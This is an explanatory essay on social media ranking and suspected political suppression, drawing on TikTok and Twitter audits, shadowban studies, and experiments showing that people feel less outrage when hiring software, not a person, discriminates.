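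Participants were right 85% of the time on algorithms that met all three conditions, compared with 54% on the rest. The lowest result in the first group was 79.6%, and the highest in the second was 61.6%. Technical complexity did not explain the difference, since people did well when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality but badly when a simple count ranked them by first-person pronouns. This suggests that users can understand some complex systems, contrary to a common assumption, but it is less encouraging about existing feeds, which mostly combine many signals.

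The invented formula behind the tax post would probably fail at least one of these conditions. Data on how often readers hide a post is not available to a user, and a weighted sum of likes, replies and hides may not be compact. She can see the post's subject, so on this account it is unsurprising if she settles on politics as the explanation.

When engagement played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants in the experiment thought that it did, which fits the theories that Eslami's team collected in 2013. Seventeen percent wrongly thought that partisan leaning mattered, though all the posts were political, which may have made them think of partisanship. Seeing a partisan pattern is an obvious first step towards accusing someone of wanting it, but it is not yet an accusation.

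A false theory of how a feed ranks posts can also predict its order quite well. Among the posts in the experiment, newest-first order agreed with a right-wing ranking in 72% of comparisons, and ranking by writing quality agreed with a left-wing one in 71%. Someone who believed that the newest-first feed favoured the right could have predicted its order correctly nearly three times out of four, and would have taken each success as confirmation. About 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One of them scored 87% by putting shorter posts first, when the algorithm was actually using a ratio of likes, retweets and views.

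An incorrect theory can even be useful to the person who holds it. In a 1986 study described in Quartz, Willett Kempton found that some people thought of a thermostat as a tap that lets out more heat the further they turn it. They were wrong, but in some cases they used less energy than people with the correct theory. One of DeVito and colleagues' participants believed that hashtags were the main factor in who saw an Instagram post, used them accordingly, and reached the intended audience. Whether the belief was true hardly mattered for that purpose, but it would matter a great deal if the participant used it to support a complaint about the company.

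Other theories survive because they are vague. More than 50 participants said they had added factors after a practice question contradicted their theory, and most of those with several factors never said how the factors combined. A theory that ranking has "something to do with" views, retweets, dates and whether a post mentioned Trump or Biden predicts very little, but it can be made to fit almost any ranking afterwards. Popowski and colleagues make a similar point about a theory from earlier research, that the algorithm shows whatever the platform wants users to see. That theory may be true, but no particular feed could be evidence against it.

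The experiment measured whether people could predict a ranking and, from their descriptions, whether they had identified the rule. It did not cover why anyone had chosen the rule, and success at both tasks would not reveal the reason. A user could work out that a platform demotes links to other websites and still not know whether the aim was to reduce spam or to keep people on the site.

Participants also had about 20 minutes with a single algorithm that never changed and was not personalised. Real users have months, which should help them, but platforms constantly alter how they distribute content and give few signs of what changed or when (DeVito, 2021). A theory that was accurate may become wrong within months, and a user who still relies on it will find that her posts have lost their audience again for no apparent reason.

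## Whether the suspected motives are real

The user suspects that someone at the company decided that posts like her tax post should reach fewer people, but at least three other things could explain the drop in views. A server may have failed, or a counter may have stopped recording views. Readers may have ignored or hidden the post, so that ordinary ranking moved it down. Or the post may have broken a rule that applies to every subject but affects political posts more often, such as a penalty on links to other websites.

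To tell them apart, she would need to know what happened to other people's posts.

| Explanation | What should happen to other posts | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | Posts on unrelated subjects fail at the same time and recover together | View counts across many subjects, error logs |
| Audience response | Posts that draw the same reactions get the same reach, whatever their subject | Likes, replies, hides and viewing time for each post |
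| A neutral rule with uneven effects | Posts that break the rule lose reach, whichever side wrote them | The rule, and how often each side breaks it |
| Deliberate suppression | Political posts lose reach even when reactions and rule-breaking match | Instructions, code, records of changes, testimony |

These predictions are rough, because a fault in one classifier, for example, might affect only some subjects. The explanations can also combine, as when a company chooses a neutral penalty because it expects the penalty to hurt one side. Comparing posts would then reveal the rule but not the company's reason for choosing it.

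### TikTok in January 2026

On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced that a group of mostly American investors was taking majority ownership of its US business. One of the lead investors was Oracle, the technology company run by Larry Ellison. *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (Allyn, 2026) describes Ellison as a close ally of President Trump. Within days, users were accusing the new owners of censorship. They said the app would not accept videos criticising Trump or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), that it was hiding videos about the fatal shooting of the protester Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and that political videos had largely vanished from their feeds. Some could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. Trump's connection to the late Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, had troubled the administration for months.

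TikTok blamed a power outage at a data centre. According to the Associated Press's *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), the outage slowed the app, interrupted uploads and made some videos show zero views even when people had watched them. A creator would also expect to see zero views on a video about ICE if TikTok had suppressed it, and the sale had just given her a reason to suspect that it had. People deleted the app 130% more often between 22 and 26 January than over the previous 30 days, although the number of daily users rose by 2%.

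In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics checked whether the losses were specific to politics. They counted public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained "ice", "alex pretti" or "renee good" (an ICE agent had killed Good earlier that month), and compared them with posts containing "trump" or "epstein" and posts containing "recipe" or "oscar". Posts on all these subjects fell almost to zero on 25 January, when users reported the outage, and mentions of ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views also plunged across political and non-political subjects, then began to rebound. The data covered more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). A severe winter storm was causing power cuts in the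 region where Oracle has three data centres, which makes the company's account more believable.

The recipe posts matter because both explanations predict a collapse in political posts. Suppose a user initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the owners were suppressing politics and an 80% chance that the outage was to blame. The fall in political posts should not change her estimate. But if she thinks recipe posts would collapse in only 5% of cases of political suppression, and in nearly every outage, then their collapse should lower her 20% to about 1%, which is (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1). The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that TikTok had an outage and suppressed posts in the same week.

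Guinaudeau and his colleagues could not rule out that TikTok had hidden some posts. It might have hidden too few to visibly change the totals, or hidden anti-Trump posts about ICE while pro-Trump posts with the same keyword offset the loss. They could not inspect individual users' feeds, and their keywords covered only a few subjects. A TikTok spokeswoman told NPR that the algorithm had not changed since the sale. According to Michigan Public, Guinaudeau responded that outsiders could now see a massive change, such as the removal of all political content, but that subtle changes were "nearly impossible to detect".

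The analysis also could not cover private messages, where the evidence is harder to explain. When Allyn and others tested the word "Epstein", some messages went through, while others triggered a notice that they might violate TikTok's guidelines. The office of California's governor, who had announced a review, got the same warning. TikTok said that it had no rule against the name and was still investigating, and IBTimes UK's *TikTok Probes 'Epstein' Block in DMs* reports that the company linked the problem to the outage. A power failure can delay a message, but it is less obvious how it would make software flag one name. Some filter presumably produced the warning, but a company that wanted to ban the word would have little reason to let many users send it. A faulty filter seems the most likely explanation, though only TikTok's records could confirm it.

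### Half a million observations from 67 accounts

The outage analysis covered a few weeks in which the whole service broke down. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) later looked for suppression on ordinary days. Ibrahim and Girmay chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of debates about Trump, Israel and Palestine, and ICE. They recorded the views, likes, comments, shares and saves of 2,753 videos every hour from 3 to 28 April, for a total of 556,946 observations. They measured reach as views per thousand followers.

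Ibrahim and Girmay found practically no gap in reach between the two sides, on either Trump or Israel and Palestine, when they reduced each account to a single value and compared the accounts. The p-values were 0.81 and 0.71. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides did not really differ. When they instead treated every hourly record of a relevant video as a separate piece of evidence, there seemed to be overwhelming proof that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts were losing reach. The p-value for Israel and Palestine was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷, and the one for Trump was too small for the software to represent.

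The hourly records were not independent evidence. A video with 10,000 views at noon will have 10,000 or slightly more at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no evidence about how TikTok treats the account's politics. Treating such readings as independent is called pseudoreplication. Statisticians correct for it with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of observations in each group and *r* is how strongly observations in the same group resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

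With 556,946 observations from 67 accounts, *m* is about 8,313. If *r* were, for illustration, 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 8,312 × 0.5, or 4,157, and the panel would be equivalent to roughly 134 independent observations. Only more accounts would make the evidence much stronger. Another year of recording would hardly help, because as *m* grows, the equivalent number of independent observations approaches the number of accounts divided by *r*, and 67 divided by 0.5 is 134.

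Ibrahim and Girmay calculated that the actual *r* for repeated readings of the same video was 0.98 and the design effect about 180, so the 173,050 readings of relevant videos carried about as much information as 960 videos. Those videos came from only a few dozen accounts. To show the effect of pooling, they randomly reassigned the political labels among accounts 3,000 times, so that no real political effect could remain. A test that works properly should find a "significant" gap about 5% of the time. The account-level test found one 4% of the time, and the pooled test 95%.

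The two sides also differed in ways other than politics. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israeli one. Views grow more slowly than followers, so measuring views per follower makes large accounts look worse. Most of the pro-Palestinian accounts' videos were in Arabic. The recordings began a median of 128 hours after posting for pro-Israeli videos, compared with less than one hour for pro-Palestinian videos.

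Even so, the audit does not show that TikTok treated both sides equally. It measured the gap in reach with Cliff's delta. For Trump, this compares every pro-Trump account with every anti-Trump account, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the anti-Trump account had greater reach from the share in which the pro-Trump account did. The estimate was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.49. At 0.49, pro-Trump accounts would have greater reach in about three quarters of pairs. A separate analysis of individual videos, adjusted for followers and the age of the video, estimated that pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with an interval from slightly fewer views to about six times as many. That is too uncertain to support an accusation, but it does not rule out a substantial disadvantage for anti-Trump videos. The audit had only 21 usable videos about ICE,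 the subject of many complaints in January, which were too few to support a conclusion.

The audit found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts earned more likes, shares and saves per view, with deltas of 0.51 and 0.64 respectively. Ibrahim and Girmay think a more engaged audience explains the data better than suppression does, but they accept that high engagement doesn't rule suppression out. I would give that concession more weight than they do.

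If a platform stopped showing a post to strangers, the remaining viewers would mostly be the author's supporters, so engagement per view would rise. One might also expect a feed that rewards engagement to give such posts more reach than competing posts, but the audit did not find that it did.

A different kind of audit did find a political skew on TikTok, under its previous owners. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with automated accounts that posed as new users. Each account watched up to 400 videos from one party's side, then spent six days scrolling through TikTok's recommendations. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own description of the project, reports that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more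 content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats.

The researchers built 48 models to test whether likes, comments, shares and follower counts could explain the skew, but none fully explained it. This is evidence against audience response as the full explanation, but TikTok also uses viewing time, which outsiders cannot see. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the skew came from deliberate design or from how the system responded to the videos available. Their result is also compatible with the later audit, since one study measured what partisan viewers were shown and the other measured the reach of partisan accounts' posts.

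### Testing the claim of a bug

Companies sometimes blame bugs for lost visibility, as Twitter did in July 2018 when it denied shadowbanning. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested that explanation on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles. They looked for accounts that Twitter left out of search suggestions, accounts missing from search results even under their exact names, and tweets that Twitter replaced with a notice that they were unavailable. These checks produce no false alarms, but they would miss a post that had only dropped down the feed, as the tax post did.

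Le Merrer and colleagues reasoned that a bug would affect users at random. In their random sample, 2.34% of profiles had at least one restriction, so a group of 703 accounts that interacted with one another should contain about 16 restricted ones, but one such group contained about 319. The probability of that happening by chance was around 10⁻³¹⁵. Users with a restricted neighbour were also nearly four times as likely to be restricted. An epidemiological model, in which restrictions spread between accounts that interact, fitted the data much better than a model in which restrictions occur at random.

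The clustering rules out a bug that strikes at random, but many bugs aren't random. If a spam filter mistakenly flagged a phrase that was popular in one community, it would restrict clusters of people who talked to one another. So would a filter that correctly identified a network of spammers, or an employee who disliked the community's politics. The clustering shows that something about these accounts led to the restrictions, but it doesn't show which of these causes was responsible.

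For *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) repeatedly checked about 25,000 American Twitter accounts during 2020 and 2021 and found that shadowbans were fairly rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadowbanned, and verified or older accounts were less likely. Twitter was more likely to push replies down the page when accounts posted about politics, whether left-wing or right-wing. These effects changed over time. A later poster from the team, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, reports that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM triggered restrictions in 2020 but not in 2021, and that 6.2% of accounts had been restricted at least once.

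Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes had earlier looked directly for political bias in *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021). They found little sign that Twitter shadowbanned right-wing accounts more often, once they controlled for incivility, bot-like behaviour and the size of users' networks. These controls make sense if the company has a legitimate interest in limiting abuse and bots, but they would also hide one kind of bias. If Twitter had designed its definition of incivility to catch right-wing users, comparing only equally "uncivil" accounts would remove the difference the researchers were looking for.

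### When neutral rules have political effects

A randomised experiment removes much of this uncertainty. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a feed that showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with others who had the ranked feed, and measured how much ranking increased the reach of tweets by politicians in seven countries from April to August 2020.

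In six of the seven countries, ranking favoured the main right-wing party over the main left-wing one. In Canada, it increased the reach of the Conservatives by 167% and that of the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, and neither governing nor opposition parties had a consistent advantage.

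When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, however, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians who reach the same 100 people without ranking, and ranking raises each politician's audience to 150. If one party's politicians both gain the same 50 people, the party's total audience grows to 150, an increase of 50%. If the other party's politicians each gain a different 50, its total audience grows to 200, an increase of 100%. A left-wing party could therefore correctly say that ranking put it at a disadvantage, even though none of its politicians had individually been treated worse.

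Most of the researchers worked at Twitter, and they had a randomised experiment that no outsider could run. They still could not say why the right gained more, though they suggested that parties might use the platform differently.

Rules about misinformation raise a similar problem. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had used a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had used a pro-Biden one. This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. A rule that suspended people in proportion to such links would produce a gap of roughly the same size.

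Fact-checkers may be biased about which sites are low-quality, but Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, reports the same result when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar pattern on X (formerly Twitter), where the Community Notes programme relies on agreement among users with diverse views. It flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

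None of this proves that Twitter was impartial. As Mosleh says, the difference in suspensions is not evidence of bias either way. A more direct test would check whether Twitter suspended Trump and Biden supporters equally often when they had shared the same number of bad links. Even a perfectly consistent rule would not show why the company chose it. Executives who knew that a misinformation policy would fall mainly on one side, and adopted it anyway to reduce misinformation, would be much like Knobe's chairman, and could expect people to judge them similarly.

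Other neutral rules are easier to overlook. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) examined whether a post's visibility depended on its links, its politics and the reliability of its sources. Tweets that linked to outside websites lost visibility by up to a factor of eight, whatever their politics. If the tax post linked to the text of the bill and the cat video linked to nothing, a rule like this could explain much of the difference between them.

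### Suspicions that proved right

Some platforms have deliberately limited people's reach. In September 2019, the *Guardian* published details of TikTok's instructions to moderators. According to BBC (2019), the instructions restricted or banned material on the Tiananmen Square protests, Tibetan independence and the religious group Falun Gong. Moderators deleted some posts and marked others "visible to self", which left them visible only to their authors. An affected user would have had good reason to think that her followers had lost interest. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, replied that the guidelines were old and no longer in use.

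In March 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by "Ugly" People and the Poor* described further internal documents, which instructed moderators to suppress posts by people they judged too ugly, poor or disabled, and to censor political speech in livestreams. The instructions make the intention plain, but the motive is less certain. According to The Intercept's headline, TikTok wanted to attract new users. A company spokesman quoted in *#SEGGSED* called the rules "an early blunt attempt at preventing bullying" and said that they were already out of use. Someone who had guessed that TikTok was suppressing disabled people's posts would have been right, but might have been wrong about the reason.

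Companies can also favour particular people. In January 2023, TikTok confirmed that its staff could boost videos of their choice, according to a *Forbes* report cited in *TikTok Employees Arbitrarily Decide What Goes Viral* (Johnson, 2023). This does not show that anyone used the ability for political purposes.

The following month, Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported a much more specific case, based on interviews and internal documents. A post about the Super Bowl by Musk, who owned Twitter, had received about 9.1 million views, while a similar post by President Biden had received nearly 29 million. Musk flew back to demand an explanation, and about 80 people worked on the problem. By the next afternoon, according to Platformer, engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted them from the usual filters. His posts then filled users'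 feeds. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the article "bogus" and threatened to sue the employee he held responsible for it.

Musk faced the same question as the user with the tax post, and his engineers offered some of the same answers. Many people had blocked or muted him, which would lower his reach through ordinary ranking. There may also have been a fault, since by some internal estimates his posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. Platformer had earlier reported that he fired an engineer who told him public interest in him had declined. Unlike other users, he could have the ranking changed without finding out which explanation was correct.

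A later case is less clear. Some of Musk's critics on X, including the right-wing activist Laura Loomer, lost much of their reach after falling out with him. Futurism, summarising a *New York Times* report, says that Loomer's reach did not recover until Musk began interacting with her posts again. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with ordinary ranking, because a reply from an account with a huge following can bring a post many readers. It would help to check whether other people lost reach when Musk stopped replying to them without any quarrel.

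### What outside data can show about intent

Outside data works best against accusations that predict a large and visible effect. If TikTok had blocked political posts on a large scale in January 2026 while leaving everything else alone, recipes would have kept their audience. The same data says very little about a few hidden posts or a small change in weights, and Ibrahim and Girmay accordingly describe audits like theirs as limits on the size of an effect, "not as a verdict on intent". (Guinaudeau and his colleagues also warn that false accusations may make real misconduct cheaper, a problem they call the "suspect's dividend".)

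Better data would help researchers measure effects, but it would not necessarily reveal aims. Huszár and colleagues could establish that ranking caused the difference between parties without knowing why. A company's logs might show that someone raised the penalty for hidden posts on a certain date. To find out whether that person wanted to reduce complaints or make political posts less visible, an investigator would need messages and meeting notes from around that time, or testimony from the people involved.

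The narrower a rule is, the more its effect reveals about its purpose. It is hard to think of an innocent purpose for code that multiplies one man's score by 1,000, so anyone who could read that code would have good evidence of its purpose. A penalty on hidden posts has many plausible purposes, and even someone who read its full source code could not tell which one was intended. Suppression is therefore much harder to prove when it works through a general rule than when the rule names its target, and a company that wanted to avoid detection would have reason to prefer a general rule.

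A lack of proof is also weak evidence that a company did nothing wrong. Before the TikTok documents leaked, a disabled creator who suspected the company of hiding her videos could have shown that similar creators got fewer views. TikTok could have replied that viewers were less interested, and the view counts alone would not have proved either side right.

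## Whether people demand less of an organisation when a machine made the decision

People who blame software for a decision may stop looking for anyone behind it. This is the opposite of mistaking a server failure for a plot, but it can also weaken oversight, because an organisation that nobody is angry with has less reason to explain or change what it does. Psychologists have studied this error mainly in hiring, where biased decisions are illegal and keep people out of jobs.

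Many of the experiments draw on a program Amazon developed to screen job applications. It penalised CVs that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and Amazon scrapped it, saying it had never been used. Such bias can arise in several ways. A programmer may deliberately give women lower scores. The software may learn to imitate managers who preferred men. It may also learn from a company's records that women tend to leave sooner, even though they leave because the company treats them badly. Only the first case requires a programmer who wanted the result, but in every case somebody chose the data or wrote the code, and somebody could have checked the scores. Even if an observer is right that a computer can't be prejudiced, they may still not know how the bias arose.

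### The outrage deficit

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) ran eight studies to test whether people react less strongly when software discriminates than when a person does, a difference they call the algorithmic outrage deficit. In most of the studies, participants read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that received many applications from women for engineering jobs but hired almost none. Half the participants read that this happened because a human HR specialist had systematically rated women lower than men in the first round of screening, and half read that a self-learning AI system had done so.

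In the first study, 230 Americans rated the screener's prejudice on a scale from 0 to 100, using statements such as "dislikes women". The software averaged 54 and the specialist 72. Participants also rated the software as about twice as objective. But they gave both high scores for having discriminated (80 for the software and 89 for the specialist), so most accepted that the software had treated women worse, though they were less sure that it was prejudiced.

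The second study measured anger, outrage and disgust at the discriminatory actions. Among 770 participants, outrage averaged 61 for the software and 73 for the HR specialist, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). If the answers follow a bell curve, a random participant who read about the specialist would be more outraged than one who read about the software about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the screener made no difference.

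Bigman and colleagues had first tested 240 people and found no significant difference, so they enlarged the sample, registering the change in advance. Five replications, covering race and age as well as sex, all found a deficit. It ranged from 0.80 standard deviations in the smallest sample (122 people) to 0.26 in the largest, a broadly representative British sample of about 1,500. The true effect is therefore probably nearer 0.26. In the British sample, the deficit was clear among men but fell just short of significance among women, the group the discrimination harmed.

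A Chinese replication, *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. The researchers combined people's judgements, emotions and willingness to act into one "moral response" score. For discrimination by education, the score averaged 4.14 when an AI made the decision and 5.05 when a human did. The gaps for age and sex discrimination were similar, at 0.91 and 0.79.

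### How much depends on prejudice

Bigman and colleagues think software provokes less outrage because people see it as less prejudiced. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. In the second study, people rated the software about 15 points less prejudiced than the specialist, and each extra point of perceived prejudice went with 0.85 points more outrage. Multiplying the two gives about 13 points, slightly more than the whole gap in outrage. Once the analysis accounted for perceived prejudice, outrage did not differ significantly between the software and the specialist.

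However, mediation analysis cannot establish whether the anger or the perception of prejudice came first. Someone already angry about the decision might rate the screener as more prejudiced, as Alicke's account of blame would predict. Bigman and colleagues therefore ran another study that varied how prejudiced the software seemed. They asked 783 people from the US and Canada to imagine that Amazon had given either a Mr Davie or a program called CompNet full control over hiring engineers, and that the result was discrimination against women. Some participants also read about the outside firm that had written CompNet. In one version, men had founded and ran the firm, which was known as a hostile workplace for women and paid them less than men. In another, women had founded and ran it, and it paid men and women equally.

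| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| CompNet, from a firm known for sexism | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| CompNet, with no details about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| CompNet, from an egalitarian firm | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The outrage deficit disappeared when the programmers worked for a sexist firm and grew when they worked for an egalitarian one. Although the rejected women lost the same jobs in every version, and Amazon had always put the program in charge, information about working conditions at the separate firm that employed the programmers changed people's outrage by almost a point. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that some of this change may have been anger at the firm's pay gap itself.

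Bigman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a further study that left out the programmers. Some of the 737 participants read that the software was like a human who forms tastes and preferences, and others read that it was a tool for calculation. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice by 13 points out of 100 but left outrage unchanged. They suggest that it also made people more trusting and forgiving, which cancelled the effect of seeing the software as more prejudiced. That is possible, but the study shows that perceived prejudice can rise substantially without making people angrier.

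Hu and colleagues strengthened people's reactions to AI decisions by combining humanlike descriptions of the AI with higher expectations of it. They think reactions are otherwise weaker because people believe AI lacks both agency and experience, the two dimensions of mind that Gray and colleagues identified. But ratings of the two correlated at 0.83 in Hu and colleagues' data, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed.

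### What people want from the company

People may be less angry about a decision and still demand as much of the company responsible for it. Bigman and colleagues report in their abstract that people are less likely to hold the organisation responsible when an algorithm discriminates, but their results on this point are mixed.

One study measured outrage at AeonTech's hiring practices twice. Before the 458 participants knew of any discrimination, those who read that software screened applicants were already more outraged than those who read that a specialist did (24 compared with 11 out of 100). After they learned of the discrimination, outrage rose to 65 and 60, and the difference was not significant. The discrimination added less outrage when software was responsible, but the company ended up facing at least as much. Asking about outrage the first time may have affected the later answers.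 People may also object to companies screening applicants with software, whether or not it discriminates.

The Norwegian study came closest to measuring what people would demand. Its 155 participants worked with technology at five companies serving the financial sector, and they imagined the discrimination happening at their own employer. Their outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 when software discriminated and 6.60 when a human did. The gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of how software works does not explain it. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two cases in how strongly participants wanted a public apology, an internal audit or an effort to hire more women. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, though it offers no sign that less outrage meant weaker demands.

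Two other studies did find that the company benefited. In one, 211 people compared a company that used software with one that used an HR specialist. When both discriminated, the software user received slightly less blame, anger and desire for punishment (54 out of 100, compared with 60). When both hired unusually many women, it received less praise (42, compared with 51). The second comparison is harder to interpret because the scenario said that the screener had systematically rated women above men, which some participants may have considered unfair.

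In the other, 225 men judged a lawsuit against AeonTech. Support for holding the company liable averaged 49 when software had rated the applicants and 67 when a specialist had. But the lawsuit concerned intentional discrimination, and participants had read that it required proof of prejudice. A specialist's dislike of women is some evidence of prejudice, whereas with self-learning software the intention would have to belong to someone who built, chose or kept using it. Participants who saw less evidence of intent may therefore have been applying the legal test correctly. The study did not ask about claims over the unequal effects of a hiring practice, which American law has long allowed without proof of intent.

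*The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (2025), an earlier version of the Chinese paper, cites experiments in which people were less willing to sign a petition against a discriminatory system when AI was responsible. A petition is a demand, so the Norwegian result may not hold generally.

### When the software seems more sexist

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) directly contradicts the central premise of the eight studies about motive. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, which makes it less likely that the conflict comes from two laboratories using unrelated methods. The four studies deserve less weight than the eight because their public record is a conference poster abstract,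 which gives neither the scenarios nor the size of the difference.

The descriptions of the software might explain it. AeonTech's system was "self-learning", which suggests that nobody programmed it to prefer men. If participants imagine an engineer writing rules, they may attribute the engineer's prejudice to the software, as they did with the sexist firm's program. Even so, they saw that program as no more prejudiced than Mr Davie. Software would probably seem worse than the human only if something made the human seem better. Bigman and colleagues note that people may assume a woman is not prejudiced against other women, so a female recruiter might reverse the result.

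### Public bodies and outside suppliers

Unlike a company's customers, people who rely on a public agency often have no alternative. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants did not hold public organisations to a lower standard of responsibility when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did.

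The Dutch experiment should have detected an effect if using an algorithm reduced the agencies' responsibility as much as it reduced outrage in Britain. Even if its sample had been divided into three equal groups, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between any two, roughly half the smallest outrage deficit that Bigman and colleagues found.

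People held the agency more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside party had. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore create gaps in accountability. Replacing caseworkers with software would do little to protect an agency from criticism, but buying the software instead of developing it might help.

This leniency is partly reasonable. An agency that bought a finished product may not have been able to inspect the code or the training data, which would have limited its capacity to prevent the harm. But it still had a duty to treat citizens equally, and it could have asked for tests before signing the contract or compared the results for different groups afterwards. If it agreed to terms that prevented it from checking, it gave up some of its own capacity. (How people divide the remaining blame between the agency and its supplier is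 a separate question.)

The outsourcing effect may also have little to do with algorithms. People might be just as lenient towards an agency that hired an outside firm of human assessors. If so, the effect is an old problem with contracting that software makes more common, because far more organisations can buy a screening program than build one.

### Delegating to a machine to avoid blame

After Air Berlin, Lufthansa's main competitor on German domestic routes, went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which it said had responded to higher demand. This did little to calm the public, and Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's competition authority, said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether he was right in *Hiding Behind Machines*.

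In one study, 149 people at a German university each solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an alternative set would determine another participant's bonus. For about half of them, the alternative answers came from a fellow participant. For the rest, they came from an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Everyone then stated, for each possible choice and outcome, how much they would add to or deduct from the pay of the person who had decided for them, up to €4.

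People who failed usually still received a small reward. In the machine group, those who did the task themselves and failed received €0.85 on average, while those who delegated it to an algorithm that failed received €1.30. In the human group, the averages were €0.73 for people who failed themselves and €0.83 for people whose delegate failed. Only the difference in the machine group was statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

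The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Finding a significant difference in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. The direct difference between the two kinds of failed delegation is €0.47, and given the spread of the answers, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Participants were also somewhat more generous to people who delegated to a machine that succeeded. Subtracting that generosity leaves an advantage of about €0.12 that is specific to failure.

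Participants also did not appear to delegate to the machine to avoid blame. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues point out that companies might be quicker to notice and exploit any leniency.

Lufthansa's excuse may have failed because its motive was easy to see. The airline received the extra money and could have predicted what its software would do once a major competitor disappeared, so people could judge the company without deciding whether a booking system can be greedy. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, the person who delegated gained nothing from the algorithm's mistake.

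### Customers and their expectations

Consumer research mostly finds the same leniency. In *When algorithms fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi reported that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm than after one by a person, though the difference shrank if the algorithm seemed more human. In the earlier version of the Chinese paper, customers were less dissatisfied with a robot pharmacist than with a human one after a prescription error, and the results for lost luggage were similar.

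Self-driving cars are an exception. According to the same review, people expect them to be much safer than human drivers and blame them more heavily when they crash. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) also mentions reports of citizens attacking autonomous vehicles. Bigman and colleagues suggest that drawing attention to an algorithm's role could reduce outrage at discriminatory decisions, but warn that it might also make discrimination seem more acceptable. If a company has advertised its hiring software as fairer than any recruiter, however, people may judge it by that promise and blame it more when the software discriminates, as they do when self-driving cars crash.

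### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflict comes from differences in who used the system and what researchers asked people to judge.

| Source | Who used the system | What people judged | Effect of using an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues | Private company | Outrage at the discriminatory actions | Lower |
| Bigman and colleagues | Private company | Outrage at the company's hiring practices | Smaller rise, but no clear difference afterwards |
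| Bigman and colleagues | Private company | Blame, anger and punishment for the company | Slightly lower |
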